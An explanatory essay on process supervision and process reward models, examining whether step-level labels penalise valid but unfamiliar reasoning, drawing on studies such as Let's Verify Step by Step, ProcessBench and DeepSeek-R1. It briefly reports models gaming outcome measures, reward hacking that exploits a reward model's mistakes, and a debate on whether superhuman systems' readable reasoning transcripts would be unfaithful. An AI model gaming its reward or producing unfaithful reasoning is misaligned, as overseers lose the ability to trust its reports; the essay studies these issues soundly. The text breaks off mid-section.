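# Process supervision as a limit on unfamiliar and superhuman reasoning

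## Step-level supervision and the worry about unfamiliar reasoning

Process supervision trains AI models by giving feedback on the individual steps of their reasoning, instead of or in addition to feedback on their final answers. Researchers have tried it mostly on mathematics, where a language model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Step-by-step feedback shows where a mistake occurred, and it favours reasoning that people can follow. The second effect raises the worry that judges may mark down sound steps they do not recognise, and that the model may then learn only the methods its judges already understand.

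The worry arises in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer is correct, so the model can get there by any route. Under process supervision, a labeler, either a person or another model, reads the working and gives each step a label saying whether it is acceptable, called a step label.

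The difference shows in a school algebra problem from the labelling screen that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose a model sets the problem up correctly but makes a mistake on the last line.

| Step in the model's working | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
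|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x. | no label | acceptable |
| The denominator is 3x − 7. | no label | acceptable |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | no label | acceptable |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | no label | acceptable |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | no label | acceptable |
| x = 7 | wrong answer | not acceptable |

Outcome supervision shows only that the solution failed. Process supervision also shows where it failed and gives credit to the five steps that deserve it.

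A different solution starts by writing the fraction as 2k/5k. Then 5k = 6k − 7, so k = 7 and the numerator is 14. An outcome check rewards this solution exactly as it would the textbook one. Under process supervision, the reward depends on whether the labeler sees why the first step is valid. Any competent labeler will see it here. The worry is that on harder problems, a valid step may be of a kind the labeler has rarely or never seen, and the labeler may mark it as wrong (a false rejection).

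Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use them to train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), that scores new steps automatically. An outcome reward model (ORM), by contrast, learns only from final answers. A PRM can reproduce a labeler's blind spots across far more reasoning than the labeler read.

### What a step label means

A step label may mean that the step is valid or that it is likely to lead to success. If the label is about validity, labelers may mistake a valid step for an error because they cannot follow it. If it is about likely success, they may mistake a promising line of reasoning for a dead end because they have never seen it work.

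Actual labelling instructions have mixed the two. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution, which could be either an incorrect statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Lightman's team used three labels. A step avoided a negative label only if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contained only computations that are easy to verify. A positive label also required progress towards the solution. Under a literal reading, a correct step gets a negative label if its computation is hard to check. This affects few steps in school mathematics, but it makes the definition of a good step depend on what the labeller can easily verify.

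The two teams also gave their labelers different aids. Uesato's annotators had a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers only the correct final answer, to avoid biasing them towards one solution path. They admitted only labelers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a set of test questions.

### The first experiments

The vocabulary is slightly older than the experiments. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from those built from task decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to those optimised end to end for results. The essay gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan,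 even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. Ought argues for supervising process because long-range forecasting, policy and similar tasks offer no timely outcomes to train on, and because a capable system will learn to game any outcome measure it is given. It also expected strong pressure towards outcome training. Ought makes human understanding part of the definition, so a system whose steps nobody can follow is no longer process-based, however good its results.

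Uesato's team at DeepMind ran what they described as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one bad step. A model trained only on whether its answers were right had a final-answer error of 23.5%, against 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their trace errors differed much more, at 19.8% and 11.4% respectively. In one case, the outcome-trained model correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but its working relied on the false statement that there are "2 days in a day".

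They then trained the solver against reward models using expert iteration, in which the model generates many candidates, a scorer picks the best, and the model learns from the picks. In the process version, the solver proposed 96 candidates for each next step, and a PRM trained on 9,856 human step labels chose among them. This gave a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8%, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the corresponding ORM version. Step-level training of the solver therefore brought no improvement and only slightly higher error rates.

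That is weak evidence against the worry. Little in grade-school arithmetic is unfamiliar to an adult annotator with the solution to hand, and both solvers had already learned to imitate human working before the reward models were introduced. The two arms also differed less than their names suggest. The ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, so the "outcome" solver was learning from something close to process feedback. Uesato and colleagues noted that one can optimise a chip layout for power consumption and area without knowing how to design chips, whereas judging the layout process takes detailed expertise. They argued that for process-based methods to compete in general, human understanding would have to improve, with help from AI systems or otherwise.

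Lightman's team worked on a larger scale, with models derived from GPT-4 and a much harder set of problems, MATH. Their labelers produced about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Only about 14% of these solutions ended correctly, because the researchers favored ones that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The dataset therefore contains many plausible errors but fewer examples of the different ways in which a whole solution can be right.

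The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, a reward model chose one, and an automatic check graded the final answer. The conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) reports that the PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The PRM also led, 72.9% to 63.8%, on recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen in training. The ORM had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, which complicates the comparison. When the researchers repeated it with small models and identical data, using the large PRM to supply the labels, process supervision still did better.

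### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the capability or money that developers give up by using a safer training method. Developers under competitive pressure may refuse to accept this loss. Lightman's team regarded process supervision as the safer method because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. It also produced better results, so they concluded that it "incurs a negative alignment tax" and hoped this would speed its adoption. They added that nobody knew how well the finding would apply beyond mathematics.

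The experiment did not test whether training on step labels makes models more capable across the board. If such training did, the worry about unfamiliar reasoning would be much weaker. At each scale, a single fixed model, the generator, wrote all the solutions, and Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning. The PRM only selected among those solutions, so the generator kept every method it had before. The worry concerns a solver that changes in response to its labels and may stop attempting the kinds of step that its judges mark down.

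Selection can reveal false rejection to a limited extent. Lightman's PRM scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so one low estimate sharply reduces the score. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60; if the PRM rates one of them 0.2 instead, the score drops to about 0.13. A PRM that gave low ratings to all unusual steps would therefore fail on problems that have only unusual solutions. It is mildly reassuring that the PRM ranked a correct solution first when asked to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator managed in only 0.1% of its attempts. But the researchers hand-picked that example, and the solution combines standard trigonometric identities, so it would be familiar to a labeler even though the generator rarely found it. With 1,860 attempts to choose from, the PRM can also wrongly reject an unconventional solution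 and still select a correct conventional one, in which case the final score won't show the error.

Only the study with the easier problems trained its solver, and those problems were too easy to require unfamiliar steps.

### "Choose two"

A commenter on an AI-alignment forum raised a broader version of this worry when process supervision was becoming popular as a safety proposal. The commenter argued that developers must "choose two" of the three things they want: superhuman capability, transcripts that faithfully record the thinking that produced the answer, and transcripts that people can read. If a superhuman system's transcripts are faithful, nobody will fully understand them. Transcripts that are both faithful and readable will come from a system that is not superhuman and will record its limited concepts. And if a superhuman system produces readable transcripts, they will simplify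 what it actually computed, as adults do when they explain things to children.

The commenter's main example is the chess endgame table, a database of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. It outplays every grandmaster, but it covers far too many positions for any short explanation to account for its choices. A remark such as "the rook needs to get into play" only vaguely describes a brute fact. The second example is the AlphaGo family of Go programs, known for a 37th move that startled expert commentators. As these programs improved, they agreed with human experts more and more often until they overtook them, and then less and less often.

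How far this argument applies to mathematics and planning depends on how closely they resemble endgame tables. A table stores only results, with no reasoning to read, whereas a proof that no person could have found may still consist of small steps that a person can check. The argument is strongest where good decisions depend on more detail than a text of manageable length could hold, and weaker where the difficulty lies in finding the steps. It also concerns what readable text can express, whereas the worry about step labels concerns what labelers will accept, and they could reject a step even if it can be fully expressed in words.

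A reply beneath the comment accepts the trade-off but disputes its urgency. People will eventually want superhuman systems, the replier wrote, but a great deal of AI safety research does not need them, and a safe system of about human level with faithful, readable reasoning could be a good improvement on the status quo. That answer postpones the problem only if developers refrain from building more capable systems when they could, by choice or because the law forbids it. The replier called that situation scary, though not impossible.

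The worry about step labels combines three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether judges reject valid steps because they are unfamiliar. Lightman's trigonometry problem suggests that a PRM need not reject steps that are merely rare, but this is a weaker test than unfamiliar steps would be. The second is whether such rejection reduces capability. It would not in the fraction problem, since a solver that lost the 2k/5k route would still reach 14 by the textbook one, but it would where the unfamiliar route is the only one that works, or the best. The third is whether labels still carry information once the model is more capable than its judge. False acceptance, the marking of a wrong step as valid, then matters as much as false rejection, because a judge who cannot follow an argument cannot reliably tell a valid step from a wrong one.

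## Why valid but unfamiliar steps can receive low labels

The reason a valid step gets a low label depends on how the step is labeled. A person may be unable to check it in the time allowed. A PRM may score it low because its training data contained nothing similar. Some developers label steps without a judge, by having a model finish the solution from each step many times and measuring how often it reaches the right answer. A valid step then gets a low label if the model can't use it to reach that answer.

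### Human labelers

Lightman and colleagues released their step labels as the PRM800K dataset, together with the labelers' instructions. Under the instructions for the main round, labelers rate each step "great", "okay" or "bad". Checking a step should take no more than about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if the labeler is rusty in that area of mathematics. The labeler may use a calculator or look up a theorem with a quick web search. A step is "bad", even if it is correct, when checking it needs pencil and paper or the theorem is too obscure for a quick search. A "great" step must also be something a smart person might reasonably try, and a suggestion that seems unreasonable for the problem is "bad".

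One solution in *Let's Verify Step by Step* shows how the label for a correct step can depend on its presentation. The model has to factor x⁴ + 4. It recalls the Sophie Germain identity, a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² + 2b² + 2ab)(a² + 2b² − 2ab), and gets (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). A labeler who doesn't know the identity can look it up by name. If the model had given the two factors without explanation, the labeler would have had to multiply them out, and a labeler who needed a pencil to do so should have marked the step "bad". A solver can often avoid this by splitting a large step into smaller ones, so the time limit mainly restricts how much a step can leave unexplained. The limit does more harm when an argument relies on an obscure result that would take pages to prove.

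The middle label, neutral, partly protects steps that look odd. Lightman's team allowed it even for poor suggestions that are technically valid, so a labeler who can verify a step but cannot see its purpose may choose it. The researchers counted neutral labels as positive when they scored solutions, so such a step does little to lower a solution's score. Counting neutrals as negative instead lowered the PRM's success rate by less than one percentage point. The neutral label does not help a correct step that the labeler cannot verify.

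Under the instructions, a step can also be "great" even if it leads in the wrong direction, provided this is not immediately obvious. But in the main round, which produced about 95% of the labels, labelers stopped at the first negative label in each solution. If a labeler wrongly rejected a step whose point became clear three lines later, those later lines received no labels that could have offset the mistake.

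Expert judges have similar difficulty. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in solutions written by language models. Most of the problems came from competitions and Olympiads. The annotators did not have to solve the problems themselves, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, which made them slower and less accurate. The researchers then gave them reference solutions, which Lightman's labelers did not have. A reference solution makes an expert more confident, but it may also make an unusual approach look wrong by comparison.

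At least three experts judged each solution, and the researchers added a fourth and fifth if the first three disagreed. The first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the grade-school solutions that were finally judged fully correct, and on 80.1% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. In the remaining fifth of the Omni-MATH solutions, at least one of the first three experts reported an error in a solution that three others accepted. Most of these were probably false rejections, although the dissenter may sometimes have been right. The rate may also understate how often experts reject valid solutions, because the researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly for lack of agreement, and these could well include valid but puzzling arguments.

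### Trained reward models and model judges

A PRM learns which features of a step's text go with high and low labels. When a step is unlike the training data, its score depends on whatever features it still shares with that data, and may be too high or too low. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues used a gradient-based measure and found that PRMs tend to select responses with similar underlying reasoning patterns. This is consistent with the worry that PRMs give low scores to valid but unfamiliar steps, but good solutions may also resemble one another because they share sound reasoning.

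A PRM can be useful even when the material it scores resembles its training steps only in a fairly abstract way. Chen's team used a PRM trained on mathematics to choose among computer programs written by a small coding model. The programs it chose solved 22.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Those chosen by a PRM trained on code solved 18.7%, and the coding model without selection solved 14.2%. On a second test, MBPP+, the code-trained PRM did slightly better than the math-trained one.

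*ProcessBench* lets researchers directly measure false rejection. It contains 3,400 solutions from twelve open models, and for each one a judge must either identify the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. The judge can be a PRM or a general language model instructed to review the solution. The table gives the percentage of fully correct solutions in which each judge reported an error, calculated from the accuracies that Zheng and colleagues published. The last column gives the percentage of flawed OlympiadBench solutions in which the judge found the first error.

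| Judge | False rejection, GSM8K | False rejection, MATH | False rejection, OlympiadBench | False rejection, Omni-MATH | First error found, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.1 | 30.8 | 68.1 | 58.1 | 17.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 8.3 | 18.0 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 15.0 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 4.7 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 23.4 | 41.6 | 34.4 | 45.8 |
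| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.7 | 20.7 | 45.4 | 32.0 | 61.4 |
| o1-mini | 2.1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 80.2 |

Every judge in the table rejected a larger share of correct solutions on the Olympiad-level sets than on grade-school problems. Part of the increase comes from longer solutions, since one false alarm is enough to reject a solution. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps in GSM8K and 8.7 in OlympiadBench. If false alarms were independent and equally likely at every step, the extra length would raise Skywork's rejection rate for correct solutions from 17% to about 27%, but the actual rate was 68%.

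The choice of cut-off explains some of the remaining false rejections. Skywork's PRM produces numerical scores, and Zheng's team used grade-school problems to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong. When the cut-off was chosen on OlympiadBench itself, false rejection fell from 68.1% to 51.9%, and the PRM found slightly more errors. A developer who tunes a PRM's cut-off on easy problems and then uses it on hard ones may therefore reject much valid work that a different cut-off would have accepted.

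The PRM trained on human labels did much better than the other two PRMs, although its training problems all came from MATH. This is evidence that human labels don't necessarily produce a narrow judge. But this PRM was also fairly lenient, and missed the first error in almost two-thirds of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions. A low false-rejection rate means little unless the judge can also find mistakes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, rejected fewer than 1% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but found the first error in only 2.1% of the flawed ones. Of the judges in the table, only o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did well at both accepting correct solutions and finding errors. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current judges would perform.

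Researchers usually combine the two accuracies into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which can hide how often a PRM rejects correct solutions. On GSM8K, Skywork's PRM has a slightly higher F1 score than the one trained on PRM800K (70.8 against 68.2), yet it rejects more than three times as many correct solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which tests a new way of training PRMs, still uses the F1 score.

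*ProcessBench* records which model wrote a solution, whether its answer was right and where the first error occurred, but not whether the solution departed from the usual method. The high rates therefore show that judges reject valid work more often as problems get harder, but not that they reject better methods, or even unusual ones. A direct test would pair a standard solution with a correct alternative of similar length and difficulty, and compare how often a judge rejects each. The source datasets already contain reference solutions, so someone could sort the correct solutions in *ProcessBench* by whether they follow the reference and recalculate the rates.

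Newer benchmarks come closer in some respects. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses open-ended problems, mostly from very recent Olympiads, with solutions from frontier models, whose mistakes are likely to be subtler. Under its strict grading, a step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) sorts its cases into six reasoning patterns. One PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team scored close to 80 out of 100 on a pattern called integration but did poorly elsewhere, possibly because of how developers build PRM training data. The kind of reasoning may therefore affect the score. But the score combines accepting invalid steps with rejecting valid ones, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from rejecting valid steps.

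### Reasoning that backtracks

Self-correction is one style of reasoning that developers had not prepared their judges to assess. "Let's Verify Step by Step" labelled solutions only up to the first mistake, and many later projects did the same. Developers commonly assumed that everything after a mistake was also wrong, which made sense for models that wrote short solutions and rarely noticed their own errors. But models trained to reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and try something else, so this assumption can give valid corrections low labels.

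*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The first set contained no mistakes, and the second contained mistakes that the solving model later corrected. A PRM from the Qwen team judged 98% of the first set and 88% of the second correct. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork's PRM, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd's. Not all of the rejections in the second set are false, because those solutions do contain wrong steps, which a judge of individual steps should mark down before accepting the correction.

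The same researchers also examined individual steps in 800 solutions, using labels from OpenAI's o1 model and from people. The Math-Shepherd PRM rejected about 62% of the valid steps and the Skywork PRM about 65%. A PRM that Yang's team trained on PRM800K rejected only about 4%. Another PRM they trained, on the Math-Shepherd data, rejected fewer than 1%, but 39% of the steps it accepted were wrong. Two PRMs trained on data from the same labelling method made opposite kinds of mistake, so the source of the labels does not by itself determine whether a PRM will be too strict.

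To address this, they changed the labelling rules. Under the new rules, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, but right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. A reasoning model applied these rules to produce 1.7 million training samples. The resulting PRM rejected about 19% of valid steps, more than the lenient PRMs did, but 85% of the steps it accepted were valid, and it had the best F1 score of those tested. These rules have not become universal. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) develops a PRM method for reasoning without backtracking and offers only a conceptual extension to reasoning that includes self-correction.

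It is harder to decide how a judge should score a solution that contains a bad step but ends with the right answer. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took all such solutions from *ProcessBench*, 15.3% of the total, and counted them as cases in which the model recovered from a mistake. PRMs were particularly bad at identifying the answers as right, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. The paper suggests that the larger models had learned more thoroughly to treat everything after a mistake as wrong.

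But Zheng and colleagues cite these same solutions as evidence that models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In some, the model may really have recovered from an error. Others may contain two mistakes that cancel out, or lack a necessary justification. A PRM that rejects one of these is wrong about the answer but may be right about the reasoning. The result therefore shows that PRMs predict the final answer poorly in such cases, but it is weaker evidence that they reject valid steps.

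Length can also make PRM scores less reliable. Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the noise in step scores, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's overall score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Their error bound for ORMs does not depend on length. In their tests across 14 subjects, PRMs also lost more accuracy than ORMs as solutions got longer. If an unfamiliar method takes longer to explain, a PRM may reject it for its length, even when each step looks ordinary.

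Filtering the training data can make this worse. Lee's team trained one type of PRM to write out its checks, using examples from another model. They kept an example only if its verdicts matched the existing step labels. Long solutions often failed this test, so solution lengths in the training data matched those in the test set much less closely than before. Chen and colleagues kept only steps for which several models agreed on the location of the error, and the filtered data produced a more accurate PRM. Such filters remove unreliable labels. They probably also remove valid steps that some models fail to recognise, but neither study measured how many.

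### Labels estimated by completing the solution

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, labels steps without asking anyone whether they look right. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one. Developers can then label the step with the fraction of attempts that succeed (a "soft" label) or mark it correct if at least one succeeds (a "hard" label).

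Suppose a valid step begins an unusual approach to a problem. A weak model correctly completes the solution from that step in 1 of 16 attempts, and a strong model does so in 12 of 16.

| Completing model | Successful attempts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | correct |
| Strong | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | correct |

The soft labels differ by a factor of twelve, although both are for the same valid step. If the weak model could complete a more conventional step in 10 of 16 attempts, that step would get a label of 0.63, ten times the unusual step's label. The unusual step might still be at least as useful to the strong model.

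The unusual step does better under hard labels, since one success is enough for a positive label. But the label still depends on luck when the completing model is weak. If the model's chance of success is 1 in 16, all 16 attempts will fail about 36% of the time, and the valid step will get a negative label. With only 8 attempts, this happens about 60% of the time. For the strong model, with a 3 in 4 chance of success, all 8 attempts will fail only about once in 65,000 times.

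Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of completing model matters by having two models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, apply hard labels to the same 1,000 solutions. The models gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less often on longer solutions. The disagreements reflect both the choice of model and chance, since repeated attempts by one model also vary. The experiment does not show how many of the disputed steps were valid, or whether they used unusual methods. A wrong step can also receive a positive label if the model corrects it or reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

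More attempts reduce the role of luck, and a stronger completing model reduces the penalty for methods that a weaker one cannot use, but both require more computing time. Yang's team used a model with 7 billion parameters and 8 attempts per step, and labelling almost a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. For the most capable solver, there may be no stronger model to complete its solutions, so developers would have to use the solver itself or something weaker. If they used the solver, its unusual but valid steps would avoid low labels only if it could reach the right answer from them often enough.

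## How low step labels change what a model learns

A low label on a valid step changes what a model learns only if the developer trains the model on a reward built from the labels. The effect depends on how the reward combines the labels with one another and with the final answer.

### From labels to rewards

Lightman's PRM multiplies its step scores. A developer can instead take the lowest score, or add the scores, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie do in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical comparison of process and outcome supervision. A product falls with every doubtful step, whereas a minimum reflects only the worst one. With a sum, a model can raise its reward by adding steps if every step has a positive score. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares process and outcome rewards in small models, warns that process feedback can lead to overly long reasoning without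 constraints on the solution as a whole.

The training algorithm then compares attempts by their rewards. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the reasoning models it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and an attempt with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

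Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Yao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) that every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. In a ten-step attempt, three steps with low scores can therefore make the other seven less likely as well.

### An illustration with two methods

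The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A familiar method solves a problem 60% of the time. It takes ten steps, and the labeler accepts each one with probability 0.98. An unfamiliar method succeeds 90% of the time and also takes ten steps. The labeler accepts seven of them with probability 0.98 each and the other three with probability 0.6 each. Suppose that a PRM has learned these acceptance rates exactly and uses them as its scores, and that labels and success are independent.

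| Expected reward | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Product of step scores | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Outcome × product | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Lowest step score | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Outcome × lowest score | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Sum of step scores | 9.80 | 8.66 |

Outcome reward is higher for the unfamiliar method, but every reward in the table that includes step scores reverses the order. A developer could also add the product of the step scores, multiplied by a weight w, to the outcome reward. The familiar method then scores 0.60 + 0.82w and the unfamiliar one 0.90 + 0.19w, so the unfamiliar method scores higher only if w is below about 0.48. If the lowest step score replaces the product, this limit rises to about 0.79.

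The reversal also depends on how often the labeler rejects unfamiliar steps. Under outcome × product, the better method would win if the labeler accepted each of its three unfamiliar steps more than about 86% of the time, so in this example occasional false rejections would not keep the model from eventually favoring it.

Whether the labels are independent of success matters little. Suppose the labeler judges the steps directly and the reward is 1 only if the answer is right and all ten steps pass. The unfamiliar method passes 19% of the time, so its average reward can't exceed 0.19, even if every attempt that passes also succeeds. The familiar method's average reward is at least 0.42, however its labels and successes overlap. Whether the labeler judges the three odd steps separately matters more. A labeler who either understands the whole idea or rejects all three steps would pass the unfamiliar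 method about 52% of the time, and its expected reward would be 0.47, close to the familiar method's 0.49.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Two solve it by the familiar method, one fails by the familiar method, and one solves it by the unfamiliar method. With outcome reward, each of the three correct attempts has an advantage of 0.58. With outcome × product, the familiar solutions have an advantage of 0.98 and the unfamiliar one has −0.73. Training would then make the unfamiliar solution less likely, even though it is correct, because the other correct solutions scored higher.

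The result is different if only the unfamiliar method can solve the problem. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage under outcome reward is about 3.9. Multiplying its reward by 0.19 leaves the advantage unchanged because the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion. So with this reward and GRPO, the damage comes from problems that the familiar method can also solve.

If low step labels teach a model to avoid an unfamiliar method on easy problems, it might also stop trying that method on hard ones. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when outcome training made a model's output less varied on problems it could solve, the loss of variety spread to problems it could not solve. Once a method is rare, the training algorithm also has fewer chances to reward it. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. At that group size, a method used in 5% of attempts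 would be missing from 44% of groups, and one used in 1% would be missing from 85%.

Developers can slow this loss of variety by penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself (a KL penalty). In tests with a model of half a billion parameters, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a stronger penalty preserved more distinct kinds of solution, but the model solved fewer problems within eight attempts.

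### Step rewards that cannot change the best policy

Some step rewards leave the order of the two methods alone, however biased the judge. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this for potential-based shaping. Let s be the problem with the working so far, and s′ the same text with one more step. The developer chooses any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each partial solution, and adds to the ordinary reward the step reward

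F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 1, the step rewards for a solution of T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

All the intermediate potentials cancel. If every finished solution has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the problem. Each method gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy (the best way for the model to choose its steps) doesn't change. The potentials also cancel for other values of γ, once the later rewards are discounted. If a judge distrusts an unfamiliar step, the model loses reward at that step but recovers it by the end.

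Ordinary step labels reward each step separately, and no later reward cancels out a low label, which is why the sums in the table, 9.80 and 8.66, differ. A developer could turn PRM scores into a potential by rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next and setting the final potential to zero. This would have no effect under GRPO with one advantage per attempt, because it would add the same constant to every attempt's reward and GRPO subtracts the mean. It could help an algorithm that credits steps individually learn faster.

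Shaping also gives up much of what developers want from process supervision. If two solutions reach the right answer, one by sound reasoning and one by two errors that cancel, shaping gives them the same total reward. To make the model prefer the sound solution, the reward has to depend on how the judge rates the steps, and a judge biased against unfamiliar steps can then change which method earns the most reward.

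Jia and colleagues proved a related result for labels that developers estimate by having a model complete the solution. Rewarding a step by the completing model's chance of success after it, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate, can lead to a worse policy. The change in that chance from before the step to after it is an optimal process reward, whichever model completes the solution. This change is known as the advantage function (a different quantity from GRPO's advantage).

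In the earlier Math-Shepherd example, the weak completing model succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts after an unusual step and in 10 of 16 after a conventional one. Suppose it succeeds in 8 of 16 when given only the problem.

| Reward | Unusual first step | Rest of a correct solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in chance, unusual method | −0.44 | +0.94 | 0.50 |
| Change in chance, conventional method | +0.13 | +0.38 | 0.50 |

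Both correct solutions score 0.50 (the table rounds each part), although the weak model can hardly use the unusual step. Soft labels would have given the conventional step a higher score. The choice of formula can therefore remove a bias caused by a weak completing model.

Jia and colleagues also question whether developers need step labels at all. Their main theorem shows that, under standard assumptions, learning from total rewards is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. One assumption is that the training data adequately cover the steps a new policy takes, so the theory offers the least assurance for steps that are rare in the data. Coverage is measured by the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step and how often the data contain it. If the data contain an unfamiliar step in one attempt out of 10,000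 and the new policy always takes it, the ratio is at least 10,000. The bound on the error of the learned reward grows with the square root of this ratio, so it would be at least 100 times looser than with perfect coverage.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of its R1 models, with rewards only for correct answers and for a required format. Its first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company had tried PRMs early in the project, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping them. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which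 the model earns high scores by exploiting the PRM's mistakes, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes computing power and complicates training.

DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It judged that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation, but it published no figures for this comparison. It also cautioned that its failures don't show the approach can't work.

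None of these reasons is that PRMs reject valid but unfamiliar steps. Reward hacking is mostly the opposite problem, since the model exploits steps that the PRM wrongly accepts. A concern about unfamiliar reasoning does appear elsewhere in the paper, where DeepSeek gives its hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit exploration. It used this to explain why R1-Zero skipped the usual training on worked examples. The model's success fits the hypothesis, but DeepSeek did not train a matching model with step labels, so the result can't show what such labels would have cost. (DeepSeek did later accept a slight loss of performance from a reward for reasoning in a single language.)

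A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with step labels and one without, and count the different correct methods each then uses. No such experiment seems to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from a reward with the opposite bias. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gives correct attempts extra credit if they use a rare strategy and less if they repeat a common one. The trained models solved more problems when allowed many attempts, up to 256, without losing first-attempt accuracy. This suggests that rewarding rare methods can widen the range a model uses. A PRM that disfavours rare methods could reasonably be expected to narrow that range, but the experiment did not test this.

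### Does outcome training find new methods?

How much a model could lose from step labels also depends on what it would have learned from outcome training instead. If outcome training lets the model discover methods it could not originally use, step labels might prevent those discoveries. If outcome training only makes the model more likely to use methods it already had, the potential loss is smaller.

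Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compare a base model with the version trained with reinforcement learning. With a large k, the base model's attempts are more likely to include methods that it rarely uses.

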